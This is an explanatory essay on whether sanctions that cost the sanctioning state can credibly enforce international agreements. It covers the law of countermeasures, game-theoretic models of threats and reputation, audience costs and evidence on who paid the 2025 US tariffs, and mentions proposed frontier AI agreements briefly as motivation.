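# Whether Sanctions That Hurt the Sanctioning State Can Enforce International Agreements, Including Agreements on Frontier AI

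## What a self-harming sanction is and why its credibility is doubted

States make agreements with one another on matters such as trade, pollution, public debt and weapons, but no world government enforces them. When one state breaks an agreement, the response usually has to come from the other parties, often as a sanction. A sanction is harm that a government or institution deliberately imposes on a state or firm because it broke a rule, or to make it comply. The state that imposes or threatens the sanction is the sender, and the state or firm it is directed at is the target.

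A self-harming sanction imposes a material cost on the population or firms of the sender, the state using it. Many sanctions hurt both sides in this way. A tariff on a treaty-breaker's goods makes them more expensive for the sender's shoppers, and an export ban takes customers away from the sender's firms. A threat is credible when the target expects the sender to carry it out because, when the time comes, the sender would prefer doing so to backing down. A target that can see the cost to the sender may doubt that the sender would.

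The same doubt applies to proposed agreements on frontier AI, which would limit or set conditions on the development or release of the most capable AI systems. News reports up to early December 2026 show no such binding limit in force between states. A November understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi covers only human involvement in military decisions and appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, had only one of the five ratifications it needs in September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

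### Enforcement without a higher authority

The simplest means of enforcement is reciprocity. Each party complies as long as the others do, and a party that cheats can expect the others to stop (the law of treaties lets them suspend a treaty after a serious breach). Nobody has to design a penalty. But reciprocity works only if the injured state still has something to withhold, and it may already have done everything it promised.

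Reputational penalties come from states that had no part in the dispute. These states may refuse new agreements with a government that has a record of broken promises, or ask it for inspections and payment in advance. Doing so does them little harm, since they are only protecting themselves. The penalty is also uncertain, because other states have to learn of the breach and treat it as a guide to how the government will behave on other matters.

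Countermeasures go further because they would normally break international law, but the law permits an injured state to take them to make the wrongdoer comply. Articles 49 to 54 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the rules. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, adopted the articles in August 2001. *Comments on the ILC's Articles on State Responsibility* (2002) records that the UN General Assembly took note of them that December and commended them to governments. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals rely on them.

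The commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, calls countermeasures a feature of a "decentralized system" and sets out how a state may use them. The injured state first demands that the wrongdoer stop and make good the harm, and it offers to negotiate. It may then suspend an obligation it owes the wrongdoer, which need not be the one the wrongdoer broke. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights or diplomatic immunity. The measure must be commensurate with the injury and as reversible as possible, and it must end once the wrongdoer complies. If the injured state has misjudged the breach, it may have to answer for its own unlawful act.

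"Commensurate" leaves room for interpretation. In 1978, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States had responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found the American response not clearly disproportionate, since the dispute involved a principle of aviation policy as well as money. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997. It held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it diverted the Danube in response to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its share of the river.

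In both cases the judges compared the harm to the target with the injury from the breach. Article 51 does not include the cost to the state taking the countermeasure among its criteria, so a lawful countermeasure can be very expensive at home. The commentary accepts that companies may lose business or even go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement.

A state can also hurt another without breaking any obligation, for instance by cutting voluntary aid or restricting trade that it never promised to allow. Lawyers call this retorsion, and the conditions on countermeasures do not apply to it. In everyday use, "sanctions" covers both retorsion and countermeasures. The commentary in *Countermeasures* calls the word imprecise because lawyers often use it for action by a group of states or an international organisation, whereas Chapter VII of the UN Charter uses only the term "measures",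 which can include armed force.

Finally, states can agree in advance that an institution will authorise or order the sanction. *Rethinking WTO Trade Sanctions* (Charnovitz 2001) traces this idea back through the League of Nations to the Sugar Convention of 1902, whose members had to put a duty on sugar from any country that a permanent commission found to be subsidising it. The main example today is the World Trade Organization (WTO). If a government loses a case there and does not comply, the two sides have 20 days to negotiate, after which the winner may ask for permission to suspend trade concessions. If the loser objects to the proposed amount, an arbitrator sets it.

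However, the winning government, not the WTO, carries out the sanction, and its own economy bears the consequences. This is part of Charnovitz's complaint that such sanctions strengthen the rules but reduce "the benefits of free trade". Authorisation makes the sanction lawful and limits its size, but does not reduce its cost to the sender.

### Three costs to the sender

To see where the costs come from, suppose Northland and Southland have a treaty that keeps trade between them open. Northland buys 10 million lamps a year from Southland at €100 each and makes none itself. Southland then breaks the treaty by shutting out Northland's insurers, which costs Northland €100 million a year and earns Southland €30 million. Northland had threatened a 20% tariff on lamps if this happened.

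Higher import prices are the most visible cost. If Southland's lamp makers do not cut their price, a lamp now sells for €120 in Northland, and households buy, say, 8 million of them. They pay €160 million more for those lamps than before, but the money goes to Northland's treasury, so it is not a loss to the country as a whole. The country does lose from the 2 million lamps that households no longer buy, because they valued each one at between €100 and €120 and so lose about €10 per lamp on average, or €20 million in all.

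Northland also loses exports, because Southland now earns €800 million from lamps instead of €1,000 million and so spends less abroad. Suppose Southland's orders for Northland's machinery fall by €50 million, costing Northland's firms €10 million in profit. (If Northland had banned exports to Southland instead of putting a tariff on lamps, lost sales would be its main cost.) Southland might also impose counter-sanctions, such as a tariff on Northland's cheese that costs the dairies another €30 million in profit.

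That makes €60 million a year. Southland loses money too. If its makers earn €20 on each lamp, they lose €40 million on the 2 million that they no longer sell. This is more than the €30 million that Southland gains from the breach, so the threat can deter it even if the tariff is not certain. The probability of the tariff only has to be above three in four, because the probability multiplied by €40 million is then more than €30 million.

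But once the insurers have left, Northland is already losing €100 million a year. If it imposes the tariff and Southland does not give way, Northland loses €160 million.

### The sceptical argument

The case against self-harming threats generalises from Northland's position:

1. A threat deters only if the target expects the sender to carry it out.
2. Once the breach has happened, carrying out the threat costs the sender's own people.
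3. Governments avoid costs that they can avoid.
4. The target knows this.

So the target does not expect the sender to carry out the threat, and the threat does not deter.

The difficulty is that Northland's incentives change after the breach. Beforehand, it has good reason to threaten the sanction, because if the threat works, Northland never has to carry it out and loses almost nothing. Afterward, the sanction can no longer prevent the breach but would still harm Northland. This argument applies even to a strong and honest government, as long as it reconsiders the sanction after the breach and the target can foresee that it will.

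Premise 1 is close to a definition, though belief comes in degrees, as the three-in-four threshold shows. The others are more open to attack.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which assumes that a government loses nothing by backing down. That may be wrong if the government cares about later years. If the tariff brought the insurers back after a year, Northland would have spent €60 million to stop an annual loss of €100 million, and other treaty partners would have noticed. Premise 3 also treats a country as a single actor, but the people who decide on a sanction are often not the people who pay for it. In the example, households lose €180 million while the treasury collects €160 million, and anyone who opens a lamp factory in Northland benefits from the tariff's protection. A finance minister who wants revenue may not mind the tariff at all.

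Premise 2 depends on the choice of sanction. If a third country sells the same lamps for €101, Northland's households barely notice the tariff, while Southland loses nearly all its sales. A careful sender can therefore avoid much of the cost by targeting goods that it can easily buy elsewhere. How much it can avoid depends heavily on the size of its economy and what it buys.

Premise 3 applies only if the sender "can avoid" imposing the sanction, and Northland could make that harder by passing a law beforehand under which the tariff takes effect automatically after a breach. Backing down would then need a new vote in parliament. This helps only to the extent that repeal is difficult, and a parliament that can pass such a law can usually repeal it. Premise 4 can also be questioned, because a target seldom knows the sender's costs and politics exactly and may prefer not to risk the sanction.

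The historical record does not settle whether governments will impose sanctions that hurt their own states. Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, starts from the puzzle that governments keep imposing sanctions although most scholars think they fail, and he cites a survey of 103 episodes in the twentieth century. This repeated use seems to count against the sceptic, who should expect governments to avoid sanctions that hurt them, but a count of episodes combines sanctions that did the sender serious harm with others that did it almost none. It also leaves out threats that succeeded before any sanction was imposed and threats that the sender quietly dropped.

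### Coercion, punishment and signalling

So far, the sender's only aim has been to change the target's behaviour. This is coercion, and a coercive sanction is worth the harm to the sender only if the target or another would-be violator responds. Governments may also want to punish the target for doing wrong, or to signal their resolve or disapproval to the target, to allies or to their own voters. The sceptical argument is strongest against sanctions meant only to coerce.

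Nossal uses a slightly different classification. He treats sanctions as a form of punishment, which may serve to compel the offender to stop, prevent further offences, or exact retribution. He treats signalling as a separate motive that has little to do with punishing wrongdoing. His main point is that a retributive sanction succeeds as soon as it hurts the offender, whatever the offender does next, whereas a sanction meant to compel fails if the target does not give way. A government that wants retribution therefore gains something even when the breach continues, and a target that recognises this motive has reason to take the threat seriously.

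The self-harm can even be useful for signalling, because observers learn more about how much the sender cares when it accepts a visible loss than when it loses nothing.

Nossal tests his view on the American sanctions that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. They included a grain embargo, which lost American farmers sales. He finds little sign that anyone in President Carter's administration seriously expected the sanctions to make the Soviet Union withdraw. Carter did speak of deterring further aggression, but by mid-January the administration was relying on a threat to use force in the Persian Gulf for that. The speeches repeatedly demand that the Soviet Union suffer consequences for what it had done, and Nossal concludes that retribution was among the real motives.

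The evidence is suggestive, but it consists largely of public statements and Carter's memoirs, and politicians have a reason to talk this way. Nossal himself quotes Margaret Doxey, another scholar of sanctions, who observed that policymakers protect themselves from later charges of failure by claiming that punishment was the aim all along. A government that wanted retribution is hard to distinguish from one that wanted compliance but did not expect to get it. A target judging a threat in advance faces the same difficulty.

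Retribution also has a legal drawback. The commentary in *Countermeasures* allows a state to take countermeasures only to induce compliance and expressly rules out punishment. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal rejected Mexico's defence of a tax as a countermeasure against the United States because it found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce American compliance with the North American Free Trade Agreement. A government that openly wants to punish takes less legal risk with retorsion, which breaks no obligation and so needs no such justification.

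## When a government gains by carrying out a costly threat

### Why the threat fails in a single encounter

The sceptical argument applies in its most extreme form to nuclear threats. In 1954 the United States announced that it would answer even minor attacks on its allies with nuclear war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts that the game theorist Thomas Schelling doubted this threat because carrying it out meant national suicide, while backing down meant only the loss of an ally's territory.

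Another economist, Reinhard Selten, devised a formal test for such threats, which can be applied to Northland and Southland. Suppose Southland believes the tariff threat and complies, so Northland never has to impose the tariff. Neither state could do better by changing only its own plan, so their plans form a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on Northland planning to impose a tariff that it would not impose after a breach, because the tariff would only add to its losses.

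Selten therefore required a plan to be the best choice at every point where a player might have to act, including the points the plan is meant to prevent. Game theorists call this requirement subgame perfection. If the two states meet only once, the only outcome that meets it is for Southland to break the treaty and Northland to do nothing.

Carrying out a costly threat does not become worthwhile just because the two sides will meet a known, fixed number of times. Selten imagined a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another, each in a different town. A price war loses the store money, so its only reason to start one is to scare off later competitors. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* works backward from the last town. There is no later competitor to scare off there, so the store does not start a price war, whatever it did before. Everyone knows this, so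 a price war in the second-to-last town cannot influence the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Eaton and Engers (1990), in *Sanctions*, get the same result for sanctions that hurt both sides. If the final round is known, the sender never imposes sanctions and the target never complies.

Governments seldom know which encounter will be their last, though, and without a known last round the backward reasoning has nowhere to start.

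### The sender's condition

Suppose a sanction costs the sender c per period and lasts T periods. Afterward the target returns to compliance with probability p, and compliance is worth b to the sender in every later period. If the sender backs down, the breach continues. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the sender gives to the next period compared with the present one.

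The sanction costs c now, c·d in the next period and so on, which adds up to c·(1 − d^T)/(1 − d). The expected benefit starts only after T periods and is worth p·b·d^T/(1 − d) today. Cancelling the common factor, the sender gains by acting if

p·b·d^T > c·(1 − d^T).

If a sanction costs the sender 10 a year for three years and the discount factor is 0.9, its total cost today is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. If compliance is worth 5 a year, permanent compliance from the fourth year on is worth 36.45 today, so p must exceed 27.1/36.45, or about 0.74, for the sender to gain. If p is only 0.5, the expected benefit is about 18.2 and the sender loses about 8.9 on average.

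The threshold is sensitive to both patience and duration. With the same annual cost and benefit, p must exceed:

| Discount factor | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means that carrying out the threat would leave the government worse off even if it were certain to succeed. A government that thinks mainly about the next election is closer to the bottom row. As governments become more patient and d approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero. Eaton and Engers similarly find that very patient governments will bear any finite cost for a limited time in return for lasting compliance.

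This example is a fairly hard case, because a year of sanctions costs twice what a year of compliance is worth. Northland is in a better position, because its tariff costs €60 million a year and the breach costs it €100 million. With d at 0.9, a three-year tariff pays for itself if p is above roughly 0.22.

Strictly, p should be the amount by which the sanction raises the probability of compliance. If Southland had a 30% chance of readmitting the insurers anyway, and the tariff raises this to 50%, then p is 0.2, not 0.5, and the tariff's expected benefit to Northland no longer quite covers its cost. If the target cannot undo the breach, p is zero, and the sanction can be worth its cost only by deterring others.

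The calculation also fixes T in advance, whereas many real sanctions end when the target complies. In Eaton and Engers's main model, the two governments take turns, each responding only to the other's current policy. If a sanction stays in force for its whole period whatever the target does, the sender can win concessions only by imposing sanctions from time to time, but if it lifts automatically on compliance, the threat alone can be enough. Their example of a sanction that lifts on compliance is the Jackson Amendment, under which the United States made normal tariff treatment conditional on free emigration.

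How much the sender can extract then depends on how patient each side is and how much it suffers, which Eaton and Engers (1992) call toughness in *Sanctions*, the published version of the paper. Oddly, a sanction that hurts the target less is sometimes more effective.

These results show that a costly threat can work, but they don't prove that it will. In the simpler version of the model, where the governments choose at the same time and meet indefinitely, "no sanctions and no compliance" is also a possible outcome. Eaton and Engers contrast their result with that of Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff, who studied bargaining over sovereign debt and concluded that creditors who would lose money by seizing a debtor's shipments "will not be paid a peso".

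### The target's condition

Southland's three-in-four threshold in the lamp example comes from a simpler calculation. A threat deters the target if

q·L > G,

where G is the gain from the breach, L is the loss from the sanction, and q is the probability that the sender both detects the breach and punishes it. Suppose Northland would notice a breach 80% of the time and would then impose the tariff 90% of the time. Each figure looks high enough, but together they make q only 0.72, and Southland breaks the treaty. Raising the chance of detection to 90% makes q 0.81, and Southland complies.

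The two conditions are connected, because a harsher sanction usually raises both L and c. A threatened 60% tariff would hurt Southland more than a 20% tariff, but it would also hurt Northland more, so Southland might reasonably think Northland less likely to impose it. Better inspection, by contrast, raises q without raising c.

### Reputation and the number of breaches left to deter

In the three-year example with p at 0.5, the sender fell 8.9 short of breaking even. It may still gain by acting if other governments are watching. Suppose a breach by any of its other treaty partners would cost it 30 in present value, and seeing the sanction makes each partner 10 percentage points less likely to breach. The sanction is then worth an extra 3 per partner, so three partners are just enough to cover the shortfall.

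A government's partners can learn from seeing it carry out a threat only if they were unsure what it would do. In Selten's chain-store story, the competitors learn nothing from a fight because they already know exactly what the chain store will do. Two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 how much changes if the competitors are slightly unsure. The lecture slides *Chain store paradox* describe the Kreps–Wilson version, in which there is a small chance that the chain store prefers to fight, because it has different costs or incentives or because it is "crazy". A government might similarly prefer to carry out its threat because it wants retribution or answers to industries that profit from the tariff.

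Suppose that several states could each break a treaty with Northland, one after another, and that each faces the same gains and losses as Southland. If Northland is an ordinary government that loses from tariffs, backing down once reveals this, and all the later states will cheat. Imposing the tariff leaves them unsure whether it is tough. So an ordinary government has a reason to act like a tough one, and because the other states understand this, even a slight suspicion that Northland is tough can deter them.

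The more potential violators are left, the smaller the perceived chance that Northland is tough can be and still deter a state. The last potential violator is deterred only if it puts that chance above 75%. In the Kreps–Wilson model, this threshold is multiplied by 0.75 for each additional state, so it is 56% with two left, 24% with five and under 6% with ten. (The calculation ignores discounting and assumes that deterring a breach is worth more than a tariff costs, as it is for Northland.) Reputation is therefore a strong motive early in a long series of dealings but weakens toward the end. It is also weak if later violators think their case is different.

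*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* presents a game-theoretic model in which a sender that expects frequent disputes with the target, as rivals do, is more willing to start costly sanctions. A sender that expects few disputes will threaten sanctions only if they would cost it very little and hurt the target a lot. But expecting further disputes also makes concessions harder to obtain, because the target wants to protect its own reputation. In the sender's condition, expecting more disputes therefore raises the value of deterring later breaches but lowers p.

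### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

So far Northland has decided alone whether to punish, but after a breach the two governments can negotiate. Southland might offer to readmit the insurers immediately if Northland does not impose the tariff. Both would be better off than under a tariff, so Northland may well accept. If Southland expects this, it can break the treaty, keep the profits it earns before the talks, and face no penalty.

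Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turn this objection into a test. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players to a stage that is worse for both of them than another stage of the same plan. If it did, the players would agree to skip to the better stage.

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1. The standard threat is that after any cheating both will cheat forever. This fails the test, because both would get 0 when they could get 2 by cooperating again. A better punishment makes the offender cooperate for a round while the injured player cheats. The offender gets −1 and the injured player gets 3 instead of the usual 2, so the injured player doesn't want to cancel the punishment.

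The punishment also deters cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, an offender that cheats gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, which is equivalent to losing 2.7 now. The offender accepts the punishment because refusing only restarts it.

More generally, Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient players can sustain an agreement if each possible offender faces a punishment that leaves it worse off than the agreement does, even if it resists as best it can, and leaves the other player at least as well off. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies an error in the proof and repairs it with slightly more demanding conditions. The prisoner's dilemma example still holds, since one can check it directly.

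A punishment that benefits the punisher is not always available. An agreement between two firms to keep prices high is renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the profits. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors, no cooperative agreement is renegotiation-proof.

A sender is unlikely to gain from a self-harming sanction alone, since it does worse while the sanction lasts than it did under the agreement. The sender is more likely to gain if the terms for restoring the agreement include something for it. Northland could insist that Southland pay compensation for the lost insurance business, or that Southland keep all its promises for a year while Northland withholds some of its own. Northland would then have a reason not to forgive the violation and simply return to the original agreement.

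How much weight to give this theory is less clear. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that if past behaviour counted for nothing, no threat could work, and they present their definition as a compromise. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a later theoretical paper, calls the treatment of renegotiation "a longstanding challenge". The 1989 theory also covers only two players. A sender with other treaty partners may refuse a deal that would suit both sides, because those partners would see it let a violator go unpunished.

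### Why self-enforcing agreements may stay small

Adding parties to an agreement does not always make punishment easier, especially if the punishment is to stop providing something that everyone shares. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examines treaties that no outside authority can enforce, and finds in two models that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. His examples include overfishing of migratory tuna, pollution of the Black Sea and damage to the ozone layer, which Barrett (1999) compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

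A simplified version with 100 identical countries shows where the result comes from. Cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 96.5, but any one of them would gain another 2.5 if it alone stopped.

Suppose each of 100 countries can make a cut that costs it 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Some of them sign a treaty to cut, and if one cheats, the others stop cutting until the cheat has spent a period cutting alone. With four members, each normally gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The other three each gain 1 while the cheat cuts alone, so they prefer to punish. With five members, each normally gains 1.5, so they would rather forgive a cheat than punish it, and the threat does not deter cheating. With three members, each would lose 0.5, so the treaty is not worth having. Four countries therefore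 sign, the other 96 benefit without cutting, and the world gets about 4% of what full cooperation would bring.

Barrett's other approach compares how well a country does inside the treaty and outside it, and in this example it gives the same answer. If a country leaves a treaty of four, cutting is no longer worthwhile for the remaining three, so they stop and the country that left is worse off. If a country leaves a treaty of five, the other four keep cutting, and the country that left is better off because it loses 1 but saves 3.5.

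Broad treaties are possible, but mainly when countries would gain little from cooperating. For example, if making cuts costs each country 98.5, then 99 countries sign, but even full cooperation would leave each country only 1.5 better off.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The countries are identical, outsiders benefit as much as members, and members can punish only by polluting more. No country is paid to join, and the treaty isn't linked to trade. Linking it to trade would let members deny outsiders a benefit, but restricting trade would also hurt the members, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) warns that powerful trade restrictions may not be credible. The number of countries matters too. If only two countries share the resource and cutting pollution costs each of them 1.5, a treaty between them passes both tests. Barrett's result therefore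 casts much more doubt on agreements that need a hundred members than on those that need two or three.

### Cost as a source of information

The calculations so far leave out that a sanction's cost to the sender can signal how much the sender values compliance. Suppose Southland does not know whether Northland's government values compliance with the treaty at 40 or at 10, and will comply only if it is convinced that the value is 40. A sanction that costs Northland 5 would not convince Southland, because either kind of government would spend 5 to get compliance. A sanction that costs 15 would, because a government that valued compliance at 10 would be spending more than it could gain.

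Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this sinking costs and gives the example of spending money to mobilise troops. He contrasts it with tying hands, where the leader loses only by backing down. A president who promises on television to impose a tariff may lose nothing by imposing it but lose votes by backing down. Fearon calls these losses audience costs. They belong in the sender's calculation, because if the government would lose more than 8.9 by backing down, the shortfall disappears. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war.

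The distinction between sinking costs and tying hands is less sharp in practice. Slantchev argues that military moves do both, and a sanction probably does too. The government can't recover what it has already lost, and lifting the sanction with nothing to show for it could be embarrassing.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether audience costs exist. He found that people disapproved of leaders who made a threat and then backed down, and disapproved more when the crisis had escalated further. That disapproval is not quite enough to make a threat credible, because carrying out the threat may also be unpopular. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not compare the two, and uses two large survey experiments to measure presidential approval after every outcome, including war. For a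 sanction, the equivalent comparison is between voters who dislike a broken promise and voters who dislike higher prices.

Historical evidence is less favourable. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders who suffered politically at home for making empty threats and found "hardly any". Leaders usually avoid making such clear commitments, and voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said.

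However, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, notes that this kind of evidence misses the cases where audience costs are largest, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing will not bluff. Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on imaginary crises. On balance, audience costs look real but too small and uncertain to make an expensive sanction credible by themselves.

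Reiter argues that governments avoid tying their hands over war. He finds that every alliance since 1945 contains language that lets members stay out of a fight. He also finds that governments, contrary to Fearon's advice, prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds later. His explanation is that being dragged into the wrong war is catastrophic, and he allows that governments may accept less flexibility when the stakes are lower. A mistaken tariff is expensive but much easier to reverse than a war, so laws that impose sanctions automatically are more plausible than automatic commitments to fight.

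### Whether costly sanctions attract partners

Carrying out a costly threat can also influence other states that might join the sanctions. A state that leads a sanctions campaign usually needs help, but its partners would prefer to let it bear the cost alone. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that the leader persuades them with threats or side payments, which work only if the partners believe it will follow through. A leader that has accepted heavy losses would look foolish if it gave up, so its partners are more likely to believe it. In 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, she finds that costlier measures went along with more international cooperation.

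This is the most direct evidence that self-harm can strengthen a sanction, but it is only a correlation. Her data leave out sanctions that never happened because no state would take the lead. She measures how expensive the leader's strategy was and assumes that a more expensive strategy makes reneging more embarrassing. Her estimates are also imprecise. The 95% range for the predicted number of countries joining in always extends down to one.

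Martin (1992), in *Coercive cooperation*, adds case studies, including Britain's sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War and the American-led embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The pipeline dispute shows that high costs can also undermine the state leading the sanctions. American firms lobbied Congress to soften the measures, and Martin infers from this that Congress would not have supported a trade war with the European allies who refused to join.

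Adding partners does not necessarily increase compliance, either. The political scientist Drezner reviewed the statistical studies and found none that showed a significant positive link between cooperation among senders and the success of their sanctions. At least four found that the successful cases had the least cooperation. One possible explanation is that leaders look for partners mainly when the target is hard to coerce, in which case the partners may still help. But these studies give a sender no reason to assume that an expensive sanction will raise p just because it attracts allies.

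## Who pays for a sanction inside the country that imposes it

A government usually cares about some winners and losers more than others, so a sanction that costs the country money can still appeal to the politicians who decide on it. The sceptical argument leaves this out because it treats the sender as a single actor that wants to avoid any national loss.

### How a national loss becomes a political gain

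Nzelibe (2005), in *The Credibility Imperative*, applies this idea to trade retaliation, in which a state that has won a WTO case raises tariffs on the loser's goods. Economists often call this perverse because it rewards producers who want to keep foreign goods out. Nzelibe argues that this reward makes the threat to retaliate believable. The protected producers are few and have a lot at stake, so they organise and lobby for the tariff. Consumers pay for it, but each loses too little for lobbying to be worthwhile. The tariff hurts exporters in the target state, who are also organised and can press their government to comply.

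A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose a government gives organised groups w times as much weight as everyone else:

political payoff = w × (net gains of organised groups) + (net gains of everyone else).

Northland could respond to Southland's breach with a 20% tariff on chairs. Northland makes some of its own chairs, though it makes no lamps. Suppose the price of a chair rises from €50 to €60 and yearly sales fall from 10 million to 9 million. Northland's own makers then sell 7 million instead of 6 million, and imports fall from 4 million to 2 million.

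Buyers lose €95 million, because they pay €10 more for each of 9 million chairs and lose about €5 on each of the million that they no longer buy. The chair makers gain €65 million and the treasury collects €20 million, so the country loses €10 million overall. But if w is 1.5, the government counts the chair makers' gain as €97.5 million, which turns the overall loss into a gain of €22.5 million. The government counts an overall gain at any w above about 1.15.

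Protected producers can also help a government keep a sanction in place. Nzelibe compares the period after a ruling to a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer losses while each waits for the other to give up. At first, the exporters injured by the breach lobby harder for retaliation than consumers lobby against it. As the target holds out, these exporters lose hope and spend less on lobbying, until consumer opposition matches their support and the government backs down. Protected producers have no such reason to spend less, since the tariff benefits them even if the target never complies. If they outspend consumers, the government can retaliate indefinitely, and a target that expects this may comply before the tariff starts.

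Nzelibe adds that a government under little protectionist pressure can pretend to face more, much as an ordinary government can act like a tough one.

Relying on protectionists has a drawback, though, because producers who profit from a tariff will want to keep it after the target complies. Their lobbying makes the threat to impose the tariff more credible, but it also makes the promise to lift it less credible. A target has less reason to comply if it expects the tariff to stay either way.

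### Organised losers

Nzelibe concedes that the people who pay for retaliation are sometimes organised too. Many buyers of imports are firms that need parts and materials, and in several WTO disputes such firms lobbied against tariffs that would raise their costs. The added cost can be large. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* describes a calculation that the 2025 increase in tariffs on inputs was equivalent to an extra tax of about 1% on American manufacturers' total production costs.

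Counter-sanctions add more organised losers, such as the Northland dairies that lose €30 million when Southland taxes their cheese. Suppose also that hotels and other businesses buy 40% of the chairs and lobby as effectively as the chair makers. The government's political payoff from the chair tariff, in millions of euros, is then:

| Organised groups | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
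| Chair makers only | −10 | +22.5 | +55 |
| Chair makers and business buyers | −10 | +3.5 | +17 |
| Chair makers and dairies hit by counter-sanctions | −40 | −22.5 | −5 |
| All three | −40 | −41.5 | −43 |

In the last row, the business buyers and dairies together lose €68 million, which is more than the chair makers gain. Giving organised groups more weight therefore makes the tariff even less attractive.

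Nzelibe's argument is therefore most convincing for tariffs on consumer goods that the sender also makes, when the target is unlikely to retaliate. It offers much less support for a threat to ban exports. An export ban doesn't protect any industry from foreign competition, and the firms that lose sales know they are affected.

### Who paid the American tariffs

The best measurements of who bears such costs come from the tariffs the United States has imposed since 2018. Most of these tariffs were not penalties for breaking a treaty, but a tariff affects prices in much the same way whatever its purpose. Economists measure its pass-through, the share of the tariff that buyers in the importing country pay through higher prices. If pass-through is 90%, a 10% tariff raises the price importers pay, including the duty, by about 9%, and foreign exporters absorb the rest.

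Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019), and later Fajgelbaum and three co-authors (2020), found that American buyers paid nearly all of the first round of tariffs. Fajgelbaum's team estimated that those buyers lost $51 billion a year but the country as a whole lost only about $7 billion, because the treasury and domestic producers gained most of the difference.

The tariffs of 2025 were much larger and covered nearly every trading partner. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, report that the average rate rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. Using trade data through December 2025, they estimate pass-through at 90%, with a range of 80% to 100% depending on the method. This estimate compares shipments with one another, so it cannot detect a price change common to all of them. They therefore add a model of the whole economy, in which the net effect lies between a loss of 0.13% of GDP and a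 gain of 0.10%, although importers paid new duties worth 0.80% of GDP. The net effect is small partly because few countries other than China retaliated. If all of them had responded in kind, the model predicts a loss of 0.34%.

Several other studies also find high pass-through:

- Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *America's own goal*, use more than 25 million shipment records and find that American buyers paid 96% of the tariffs. When the United States suddenly raised tariffs on Brazil and India, exporters there kept their prices and shipped less.
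- Azzimonti and Titcomb (2026), in *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025*, use the duties that customs officers actually collected and find pass-through close to 100%.
- Economists at the New York Fed find a slight decline over the year. ITIF (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports their estimates as 94% for January to August and 86% by November.

WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock* gives a much lower estimate, that American buyers paid 53%. The Tax Foundation attributes this result to the trade economist Caroline Freund. She objects mainly that the other studies give every combination of product and country equal weight, so a type of textile with $300 of imports counts as much as $82 billion worth of cars. When she weights them by value, she finds that the largest suppliers absorb much of the tariff, in some cases about 70%, while small suppliers absorb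 almost none.

Weighting by value makes sense for calculating a country's total cost. But her estimate differs from the others in more than weighting. She finds that Indian makers of cotton bedsheets cut their prices by 16%, whereas Hinz and colleagues find no general price cut by Indian exporters. American buyers probably paid most of the cost, but the exact share is less certain than the many estimates near 90% suggest.

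The difference could decide whether a threat is credible. The lamp example assumed that Southland's makers would not cut their price. Suppose instead they cut it enough that a lamp sells for €110 with the tariff, and Northland's households buy 9 million. The households lose €95 million, but the treasury collects €165 million. Even after losing €40 million on machinery and cheese, Northland is about €30 million better off for imposing the tariff. Southland's lamp makers now lose €95 million instead of €40 million, so the threat deters the breach if Southland thinks the chance of a tariff is above about 32%, rather than 75%. A country can expect such a price cut only if its suppliers cannot easily replace it as a buyer.

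A government can also reduce the cost to its own firms by granting exemptions. *Tariffs Incidence* (2025) finds that exemptions, shipping delays and gaps in enforcement kept the rates importers paid in 2025 at about half the official rates. This makes a large tariff easier to tolerate at home, but the exemptions also benefit the target's exporters.

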